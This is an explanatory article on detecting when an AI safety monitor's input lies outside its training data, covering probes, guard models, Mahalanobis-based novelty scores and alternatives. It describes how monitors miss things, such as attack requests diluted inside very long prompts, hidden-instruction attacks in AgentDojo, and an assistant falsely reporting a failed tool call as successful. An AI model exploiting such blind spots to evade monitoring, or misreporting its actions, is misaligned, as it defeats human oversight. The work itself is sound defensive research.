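# Detecting when an AI monitor's input lies outside its training data: distance-aware uncertainty and novelty scores on hidden activations

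## When a monitor's input lies outside its training data

A monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations for harm or misbehaviour. Companies that serve large language models use monitors as a second line of defence, because training a model to refuse harmful requests still leaves gaps that determined users find. A monitor learns from labelled examples but returns a score for any input, and the score does not show whether the input resembles those examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to distinguish inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution) from those that do not (out-of-distribution).

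Some monitors are guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are pre-trained language models fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe. Others are probes, which are much smaller classifiers, often just a weighted sum, that take their input from inside another model. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers and updates that vector at each layer. The vector at a given layer is the model's hidden activations, or features, for that token. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe that reuses them adds almost no computation.

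McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a typical monitor to detect conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o. The test data came from other sources, such as medical transcripts, mental-health discussions, tool-use dialogues and hostile prompts in several languages. The probes performed well overall, with about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors, but they made some odd errors. One probe rated a message as high-stakes when its writer had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and the rating changed once the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

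The training support of any such monitor is the region of activation space where its training examples are dense enough to justify its scores. On inputs outside this region, the monitor extrapolates in a way that depends on its mathematical form, which nobody chose with such inputs in mind.

### A confident score where there are no data

To see the problem in two dimensions, suppose a probe takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as input. Its harmful training examples form a round cloud centred on (1, 0), and its harmless ones form a similar cloud centred on (−1, 0). Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The best classifier for these data has weights (2, 0). It computes the logit 2x₁ + 0x₂ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. At the centre of the harmful cloud, the logit is 2 and the probability of harm is 0.88.

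Now take an input at (5, 40), about forty standard deviations from anything in training. The logit is 2 × 5 + 0 × 40 = 10 and the probability is 0.99995, so the probe is much more confident about this input than about a typical harmful example. This is because the logit keeps growing along the first coordinate, the only direction that separated the classes, while the second coordinate, which makes the input so unusual, has a weight of zero.

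The zero follows from what a classifier computes. For a round Gaussian cloud, the log density at a point is, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance to the centre. At (5, 40) that gives −808 for the harmful cloud and −818 for the harmless one. Both densities are tiny, since e⁻⁸⁰⁸ is about 10⁻³⁵¹. But the classifier uses only the difference between the log densities, which is 10. Its output of 0.99995 is therefore the correct probability that the point came from the harmful cloud, given that it came from one of the two. The size of the log densities, which would have shown that the point almost certainly came from neither cloud, is lost in the subtraction. Most methods for detecting OOD inputs are attempts to recover some version of it.

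Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used the same two-cloud construction in 200 dimensions. When they shifted the data along the dimensions that carry no information about the label, larger shifts were no easier to detect from the classifier's confidence, for the reason just given.

Deeper classifiers can also be overconfident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. If almost any input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, and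 each class's logit then changes linearly with the scale. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem needs an unbounded input space and a mild condition on the weights, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Still, neither rescaling the classifier's output nor rejecting low-confidence answers will detect these inputs. The paper also showed that a network whose units respond to distance from the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so the overconfidence comes from the ReLU architecture and is not a property of all classifiers.

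### Harmful, ambiguous or unfamiliar

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an input is harmful, whether the monitor gives its labels similar probabilities, and whether the input is unlike the training data. The probe above can give its labels similar or very different probabilities, both on inputs that resemble its training data and on inputs that don't.

| Input | Probability of harm | Distance to nearest class centre |
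|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0, 40) | 0.50 | 40.0 |
| (5, 40) | 0.99995 | 40.2 |

The point (0, 0) is ambiguous but familiar, since many training examples from both classes lie around it. The point (5, 40) is unfamiliar but unambiguous. Neither column shows whether the input is actually harmful.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with real text. In the training data, every call an assistant makes to a software function succeeds and is labeled "safe". In the test conversation, the call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model was trained only on safe function calls, so it classifies the lie as safe. Feng and colleagues propose adding a second detector that measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the error message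 stands out on that measure.

Uncertainty is called aleatoric if it would remain however much training data one collected, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. In the table, the uncertainty at (0, 0) is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty should be high at (5, 40), but the probe's output doesn't reflect it.

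Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available to the monitor. A question about exploiting a software flaw may come from an attacker or from someone paid to fix it, and seeing more similar questions won't show which. The uncertainty looks aleatoric, but it may be reducible if the monitor also receives the user's history. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but become separable when a second is added. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the usual split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The convention is still useful for a monitor because an ambiguous input needs more context or a better judge, while an unfamiliar one needs new training examples, or at least a person to look at it.

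### Changes of meaning and changes of form

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that the training labels don't cover. In a covariate shift, the input's form changes but its meaning doesn't. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the two with a vision system that encounters its first bicycle and one that encounters familiar objects at night. For text, Arora and colleagues use the terms semantic shift and background shift. A request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for a flight-booking assistant. A move from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift for a sentiment classifier, because "movie" becomes "book" but "beautifully" is still praise. On real datasets, Arora and colleagues found that low classifier confidence was the better sign of new categories, while low probability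 of the text under a language model was the better sign of a new domain for nearly every pair of datasets.

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD build on this distinction. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, uses near-OOD for data that differ from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD for data that also differ in form, which makes them easier to spot. For a monitor trained on English chats about fraud, an English chat about a scam that nobody had labelled would be near-OOD, and the same scam in the comments of a computer program would be far-OOD.

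It is risky to assume that a monitor can handle inputs that differ from its training data only in form. Image researchers often treat such inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a good classifier should cope with them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on only short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks. It missed 99.13% when the researchers placed similar requests before, after or inside large code repositories, in prompts that could approach a million tokens.

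Averaging the token scores explains most of this. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 60 tokens, the mean is 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives a mean of −0.9997, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. An operator would not have noticed the problem from the alarm rate, because the same probe flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, which looks like good behaviour. Kramár and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by changing how the probe combines token scores, so that a short stretch of high scores can decide the outcome. The version they selected missed 3.03% of the long attacks. Their work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but they could make this repair because they already knew to test for the shift to long prompts.

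### From activations to an alarm

To catch shifts that nobody tested for, the operator usually runs the training examples through the model and stores their activations at some layer, commonly pooled into one vector per conversation. When a new input arrives, the system extracts its activations in the same way and computes a novelty score, a number that rises as the input looks less like the stored examples. It flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. (Some papers, including *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar input.) The operator sets the threshold using a calibration set, a batch of held-out in-distribution inputs used for nothing else. To flag 1% of ordinary traffic, the operator picks the value that 1% of the calibration inputs exceed.

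How to handle a flagged input is a separate choice. The system can block the response, escalate the conversation to a slower and more expensive monitor, or queue it for human review. People can review only a limited number of flagged inputs.

Many monitoring systems already escalate some inputs, but their rules for doing so tend to be poorly suited to catching inputs outside the training data. McKenzie and colleagues send a conversation to a large language model when the probe's score is close to the median score. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds and use the language model only when the probe's score falls between them. On their data, passing on about 8% of queries gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone. Both rules, however, escalate inputs only when the probe's score is ambiguous. The probe gives the input (5, 40) a probability of 0.99995, so the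 system would accept the probe's result without escalating. The same would happen at (−5, 40), which the probe would clear just as firmly.

### Measuring a detector

At any given threshold, a detector has a false positive rate (FPR), the share of ordinary inputs that it flags, and a recall, the share of target inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against FPR, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers also report the FPR at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of targets.

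"Target" means a harmful input for a monitor, but usually an OOD input, harmful or not, for a novelty score. When the targets are OOD inputs, an AUROC of 0.99 means that the score detects a particular kind of novelty well, but it does not measure how well the score detects harm.

Operators care most about how a detector performs at very low false positive rates (FPRs), because they handle so much ordinary traffic. At an FPR of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day gets 10,000 false alarms daily. AUROC gives very little weight to the low-FPR part of the curve. For example, two detectors might each score 1,000 ordinary inputs and 100 targets. Detector A scores 50 ordinary inputs above every target and the other 950 below every target. Detector B scores 90 targets above every ordinary input and the other 10 at the median of the ordinary inputs.

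| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0% | 90% |
| FPR at 95% recall | 5% | 50% |

At an FPR of 1%, which allows ten false alarms, detector A catches no targets because its ten highest-scoring inputs are all false alarms. Yet the two detectors have the same AUROC, and detector A looks ten times better when they are compared by FPR at 95% recall.

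Real monitors show milder versions of the same problem. The high-stakes probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the shifted test sets, but McKenzie and colleagues report that the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts across nine language models and found two methods that differed by only 0.014 in AUROC but by 7.9 percentage points in recall at 3% FPR. They attribute this mismatch to the easy, lexically obvious prompts that dominate the average.

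*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 successful attacks at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. The sample is small (Gao had set a minimum of 40), and the two figures use different units. The AUROC ranks single attempts at a task, whereas the false-alarm budget applies to groups of ten attempts, and one alarm is enough for a group to count. This difference matters because a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of single attempts will, if the attempts are independent, raise at least one in 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of harmless ten-attempt tasks.

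## Mahalanobis distance on hidden activations

A classifier uses only the difference between two log densities, so its output doesn't show how high or low they are. The simplest way to recover this information is to fit a Gaussian to the training activations and measure how far a new input's activations lie from its centre. Ordinary distance was enough in the two-cloud example because the clouds were round. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a displacement that is routine in one direction can be extreme in another. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool in statistics, accounts for this by measuring displacement in standard deviations.

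Suppose the training data have mean (0, 0), with standard deviation 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and (0, 2) is four, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. Most papers use the squared distance, here 1 and 16, which ranks inputs in the same order.

The distance also accounts for correlations between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. At both (1, 1) and (1, −1), each feature is one standard deviation from its mean. But the squared distance is 1.05 for the first point and 20 for the second, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

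In general, for an activation vector z,

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. As with the round clouds, the log density is a constant minus half of D², so a high score means a low density.

### From training activations to a score

The procedure has four steps.

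1. Choose a layer and a way to pool the token vectors, and store one pooled vector per training conversation.
2. Average the vectors to get μ, then average the products (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over all examples to get Σ.
3. Invert Σ, usually after adjusting it in one of the ways described below.
4. For each new input, compute D² and compare it with the threshold.

Neither the model nor the monitor needs retraining. With 4,096 features, the inverse covariance matrix holds about 17 million numbers, and computing a score takes about one multiplication for each. That is roughly 0.2% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model does per token.

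The choice of layer can make a large difference. Many papers use the last hidden layer, just before the classifier's output. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays without implanted devices and tested whether the distance would detect X-rays with pacemakers. In one network the AUROC was 0.57 at the last hidden layer and 0.75 at the best layer. When they trained on men's scans and tested on women's, a different layer did best, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 at the last hidden layer. They could identify the best layers only because they had examples of each anomaly. An operator can instead run detectors at several layers and flag an input if its distance at any layer exceeds that layer's threshold, but four detectors that each flag 1% of ordinary inputs can together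 flag up to 4%.

Researchers also pool tokens differently. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system for updating guard models after deployment, averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2026) uses only the last token of the prompt, whose vector can draw on all the tokens before it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in models that control robots, computes a separate distance for each token position and takes the largest, so a single unusual token is not averaged away. This approach is harder to apply to conversations, because token positions in free-form text have no fixed role.

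### One Gaussian or one per label

When the training data have labels, the operator can fit a separate mean for each class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced this version for image classifiers. All classes share one covariance matrix, which is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples, where μ_c is the mean of the example's class. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

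If two equally common classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The probe with weights (2, 0) is an example, since its class centres differ by (2, 0) and its clouds have variance 1 in every direction. A monitor can therefore compute both a harm score and a novelty score from the same two means and covariance matrix. The harm score's logit is half the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances to the two means, and the novelty score is the smaller of those squared distances.

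Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. At an FPR of 5%, the classifier's confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. They raised this to 96% by combining scores from several layers and nudging each image towards its nearest class before scoring. They set the layer weights by training a detector on validation samples, and such tuning does not always work on other anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, report a case in which the tuned score's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.719 on a kind of anomaly not used in tuning.

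A single Gaussian fitted to all the training data is simpler, but it gives low novelty scores to points between classes. Suppose two classes are centred on (10, 0) and (−10, 0), each with variance 1. The point (0, 0) is ten standard deviations from the centre of each class, so its class-conditional score is 100. A single Gaussian has its mean there, so the point's score is zero. In practice the difference may be small. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that both versions had an AUROC of 0.939 on the house-number test.

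### Dilution in high dimension

Each dimension of the activation space adds to the score, even those where the input is ordinary. For Gaussian data, the squared distance D² is a sum of independent terms, one per dimension. Each term is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has mean 1 and variance 2. In 4,096 dimensions, D² for an ordinary input therefore averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.

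Suppose an input lies five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and is ordinary in all the others. The shift adds 25 to its expected score, which is less than a third of the score's standard deviation on normal inputs. At an FPR of 1%, a detector that used only the affected direction would catch over 99% of such inputs. The full score catches about 2%, and its AUROC is 0.58.

Small shifts in many directions are much easier to detect. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds 0.09 × 4,096, or about 369, to the squared distance. The full score then catches about 94% of inputs at the same FPR, even though no single direction looks unusual. So the score may easily detect a change of language or format that affects much of the activation vector, but miss a new kind of harm that changes one or two directions.

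In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed dilution in a real network. They trained it on CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 categories, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the distance into contributions from the uncorrelated principal directions of the covariance matrix. The OOD images were clearly farther out in the 120 directions of largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like the training data, but those directions contributed a large part of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

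### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues propose the relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy. They fit a second, background Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels. The relative score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, using the shared covariance, minus the squared distance to the background mean, using the background covariance. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are almost the same, so their contributions cancel. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

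The benefit depended on whether the network had been fine-tuned for the task. BERT, an early language model, was tested on detecting requests outside the intents that an assistant was built to handle. Without task-specific training, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known intents, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that only add noise. On a genomics task, however, the plain distance reached only 0.559 after fine-tuning, while the relative one reached 0.720. For another genomics network, the plain distance became worse at detecting novel inputs during training even as the classifier's accuracy improved, so higher accuracy does not guarantee better novelty detection.

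These results suggest that the relative distance should suit probes, which read activations from models not fine-tuned for monitoring. But most monitors have only two labels, safe and unsafe, and in that case the subtraction removes too much. The table shows both scores for the four points from the earlier probe example. The background Gaussian has mean (0, 0), variance 2 along the first axis and variance 1 along the second.

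| Input | D² to nearest class | D² to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 40) | 1,601 | 1,600 | 1 |
| (5, 40) | 1,616 | 1,612.5 | 3.5 |

The relative score does not distinguish the unfamiliar point (0, 40) from the familiar point (0, 0). The background covariance equals the shared covariance plus the spread between the class means, and two means differ along only one line. The contributions from all other directions cancel, so the score depends only on the logit of the linear classifier defined by the same means and covariance, and it adds no information to that classifier's output. With 100 classes, the means can differ along up to 99 directions, which is why the method could work on CIFAR-100. To benefit from it, a monitor's operator would have to divide the training data into many topics or fit the background to different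 data.

### Small variances and too few examples

An earlier finding seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' account of which directions matter. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided its 512 principal directions into the nine with the largest variance and the other 503. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with the top nine, the same as with all 512, and 20.5% with the rest. But the 503 small-variance directions were better at detecting images of house numbers, which are not a CIFAR-10 class. Their AUROC was 0.941, slightly above the score with all 512, compared with 0.881 for the top nine.

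The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of novelty, an explanation Ren and colleagues also point to. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both subject and appearance, so they are far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar photographs of different things. An operator who doesn't know what the next unfamiliar input will look like has little basis for discarding either group of directions. One encouraging implication of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result for monitoring is that the distance can use information the classifier ignores.

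Small-variance directions can dominate the score because the distance divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction. A displacement of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score where the variance is 1, and 100 where the variance is 0.0001. For example, if every training conversation began with the same instructions, the activations might hardly vary in some directions, and a harmless rewording of the instructions could produce a very high score.

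These small variances are also the hardest to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are no more examples than features, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction, and the matrix has no inverse. This can easily happen with a monitor. The activation vectors of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, and the high-stakes probes were trained on about that many conversations.

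Having more examples than features does not remove the problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and the operator estimates the covariance of 4,096 features from 8,192 examples. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix turns the lowest estimate into a weight of nearly 12 instead of the correct 1. Because the estimate fits random variation in the training examples, those examples score 4,096 on average, while new inputs from the same distribution score about 8,190. A threshold set on the training scores would flag nearly all ordinary traffic, so the calibration set must be held out.

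Shrinkage reduces these errors by mixing the estimated covariance matrix Σ with a simpler one. A common choice is (1 − α)Σ + ατI, where I is the identity matrix, τ is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. In the example above, α = 0.5 narrows the range of variances from 0.09–2.9 to about 0.54–1.96. Too much shrinkage removes real differences in variance, and at α = 1 the score is Euclidean distance on a different scale. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a ridge estimator, which is of this general type, for the inverse covariance of language-model activations.

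A pseudo-inverse also makes the calculation possible, but it inverts only the non-zero variances and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero, so it is a poor choice for detecting novelty. If all the training data lay on the horizontal axis with variance 1, a pseudo-inverse would give the point (0, 40) a score of zero. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 would give the vertical direction a variance of 0.05, and the same point would score 32,000.

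Another option is to estimate only the variance of each feature and ignore correlations, as *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) does with a related distance. This needs far fewer examples, but it would give the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the correlated example the same score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance instead of keeping it fixed. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 on four near-OOD image tests, so a good part of its weakness on near-OOD inputs may come from the covariance.

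### Activation vectors of different lengths

The shared covariance distorts distances when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose one class has variance 16 in some direction and another class of equal size has variance 1, so their shared variance is 8.5. An input 4 units from the second class's mean in that direction is four of that class's standard deviations away, but it adds only 16/8.5, or about 1.9, to the squared distance.

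Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why Mahalanobis distance worked very well on some image classifiers and badly on others with similar accuracy. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian should nearly all have about the same length. Müller and Hein found that the activation vectors varied widely in length, both between and within classes, in the classifiers where the distance worked badly. In SwinV2-B, one of these classifiers, inputs with short activation vectors received low novelty scores whether they were in-distribution or not. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, which explains why they sometimes received low novelty scores despite being obviously unlike the training data.

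They fix this by dividing each activation vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). In SwinV2-B, this made the variances of the classes more alike and greatly weakened the link between length and score. The detector for a SwinV2 model failed on ten of 17 sets of synthetic images before normalisation and on none afterwards.

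Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using five sets of OOD images. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the plain distance missed 42.5% of the OOD images on average, and the normalised one missed 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, the figure fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. The normalised distance was the best method tested for 30 of the 44 models. It did slightly worse than the plain distance for three models, two of which were trained with a recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths.

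A detector that misses a third of OOD images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones is still far from what a busy monitoring system needs. All 44 models were image models, so the size of the gain on language-model activations has to be tested separately. Normalisation also prevents the detector from catching inputs whose activations are unusual only in their length. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) are identical once each is divided by its length.

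### Screening requests to a language model

Before guard models became common, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the distance to a chatbot's inputs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had one set of prompts from people seeking help and another from people trying to provoke harmful answers. They fitted a single Gaussian to the activations of the first set alone and tested whether prompts from the second lay unusually far from it. This method needs no examples of harmful prompts, and in principle it also catches requests that are merely strange or off-topic.

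The helpfulness prompts had no classes, so the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian would have been identical, and the relative distance would have been zero for every input. Bai and colleagues therefore used a background with the same variances but no correlations. Their score is the squared distance under the full covariance matrix minus the squared distance under its diagonal. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18, and (1, 1) scores 1.05 − 2 = −0.95. The score is high for inputs that combine features in unfamiliar ways. But (10, 10) scores about −95, far below the mean's score of zero, so an extreme input that follows the usual correlations is rated more familiar than a typical one.

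The screen worked better on larger models, and in those the middle layers did best. The highest AUROC was about 0.85, from a model with 52 billion parameters. When Bai and colleagues gave the detector ten examples of harmful prompts, the AUROC on that model rose to 0.94. With the same examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached without them. The result without examples is hard to interpret as a measure of harm detection, because the score measures distance from the helpfulness prompts, and other differences between the two collections, such as tone or length, could contribute to it.

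More recent systems compute distances to labelled classes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues average the activations of safe prompts and of unsafe prompts at each layer of a language model, giving two "prototypes" per layer. They compare a new prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two prototypes, turn the result into a probability of harm for each layer, and combine the layers with learned weights. Most of the weights are zero, so only a few layers affect the result. These layers were mainly in the middle of the network for Mistral and near the end for OLMo2.

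The evaluation used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, averaged over eight datasets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Euclidean distance at the last layer scored 77.2, Mahalanobis distance at the same layer scored 86.3, and the multi-layer version scored 88.3. The OLMo2 version scored 90.2, compared with 88.9 for the best guard model tested. The method adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process the prompt and works reasonably well with 1,000 training examples.

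This is strong evidence that covariance matters in language-model activations, but the method is a harm classifier and does not detect novelty. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested it on datasets it had not been trained on, it kept more of its accuracy than earlier probes did. That result shows how well the labels carry over to new data, but not whether the method can detect that the data are new. In the two-cloud example, comparing the distances to the two class centres still does not distinguish (0, 40) from (0, 0).

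*AdaptiveGuard* uses the same quantities (a safe mean, an unsafe mean and a shared covariance) but flags an input when the smaller of its distances to the two means exceeds a threshold. It would give the two points scores of 1 and 40. Feng and colleagues also use a Mahalanobis score on the guard model's activations as one version of their separate novelty detector.

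## Density, nearest-neighbour and likelihood scores

Mahalanobis distance treats the training activations as one cluster, or as one cluster per label. A monitor's training data are usually more varied. The "safe" examples, for instance, may fall into separate clusters for medical questions, computer code and role-play. Several other scores allow for gaps between clusters, and they differ in what the operator has to store and how much computation each new input takes.

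### Two clusters and the gap between them

Suppose ten training examples form two groups of five. One group consists of (10, 0), (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The other has the same pattern around (−10, 0). The overall mean is (0, 0), and the variance is 100.4 along the first axis and 0.4 along the second. The table gives three scores for three new inputs.

| Input | D² under one Gaussian | D² to the nearer of two Gaussians | Distance to third-nearest example |
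|---|---|---|---|
| (10.5, 0.5), inside a group | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| (10, 5), above a group | 63.5 | 62.5 | 5.1 |
| (0, 0), midway | 0 | 250 | 10 |

As in the earlier example with two classes, a single Gaussian gives the midpoint a score of zero, even though the nearest training example is nine units away. The other two scores rank the midpoint as the most unusual of the three.

The middle column comes from a Gaussian mixture, which models the density as a weighted sum of Gaussians:

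p(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of the data in component c. The novelty score is −log p(z). When the components are far apart and have the same size and shape, this ranks inputs almost exactly by distance to the nearest component mean. The fitting procedure needs no labels. It alternates between dividing each example among the components that explain it best and re-estimating each component from its examples.

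If each component has its own covariance matrix, eight components need eight times the storage and computation of one Gaussian. Each covariance is also estimated from only a fraction of the examples, and there were often too few even for a single Gaussian. Sharing one covariance matrix among the components eases both problems but assumes that all clusters have the same shape.

### Distance to the nearest examples

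The method in the last column requires no fitting. The operator stores every training vector, computes the new input's distance to each, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. For 8,000 stored vectors of 8,192 features, that takes about 66 million multiplications, roughly the same as one Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix. Computation and storage both grow with the training set, and a million examples would mean storing about 8 billion numbers. Approximate search indexes reduce the number of comparisons but sometimes miss a neighbour.

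With k = 1, a single stray training example makes every input near it look familiar. If k is larger than the number of training examples in a group, ordinary inputs near that group can look unfamiliar. With k = 6 in the example above, the sixth neighbour of the ordinary input (10.5, 0.5) belongs to the other group and is 19.5 units away, while the midpoint's is only 10.05 units away, so the midpoint again looks more familiar. A monitor with only a handful of training examples on some topic could have this problem.

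Nearest-neighbour distance also applies one threshold to regions that may have very different densities. Suppose the training data contain automated tool calls that lie about 0.1 apart and free-form chats that lie about 5 apart. A new tool call at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour is very unusual, but it scores lower than an ordinary chat, which scores about 5.

The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the average local density of an input's neighbours by the input's own local density. The local density at a point is one divided by the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. (In the full definition, any distance shorter than the neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbour is raised to that value, which makes the estimate more stable.) The odd tool call scores about 10/1 = 10, and the ordinary chat about 1. If the operator stores the local density of every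 training example, a new input needs only one neighbour search. Near-duplicates are a weakness, because a trivial change to a message that appears thousands of times in the training data can produce an enormous score.

### Flows and perplexity

A normalising flow is a neural network f that maps activations to new coordinates in which the training data look like a standard Gaussian. The mapping is invertible, so the density in the original space follows from the change-of-variables formula:

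log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|.

J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space around z. The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance is the special case in which f is linear, so the stretching is the same everywhere. A flow can stretch space by different amounts in different places, so it can fit curved or uneven clouds of points. The operator must train the network, but afterwards stores only its weights and runs it once per input.

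Two separate clusters are hard for a flow to model because a continuous invertible mapping cannot remove the gap between them. It has to compress the gap into a thin region near the centre of the Gaussian. The midpoint between the clusters then lands at or near the centre, and only the determinant, which is tiny there, shows that it is unusual. An operator who scored inputs by their distance from the centre in the new coordinates would treat the midpoint as typical, the same mistake as with one Gaussian.

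Perplexity uses the text and not the activations. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The operator stores a language model and runs it over the text, which takes almost no extra storage or compute if the monitored model reads the text anyway.

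Like the probe that averaged its token scores, perplexity can miss a short strange passage in a long text. Scoring short windows separately avoids this. A harder problem is that a general language model's perplexity measures how much a text differs from that model's training data, which may be very different from the monitor's. The operator can fine-tune a copy of the model on the monitor's training text and subtract the original model's log-likelihood from the copy's, but this requires running two models on each input.

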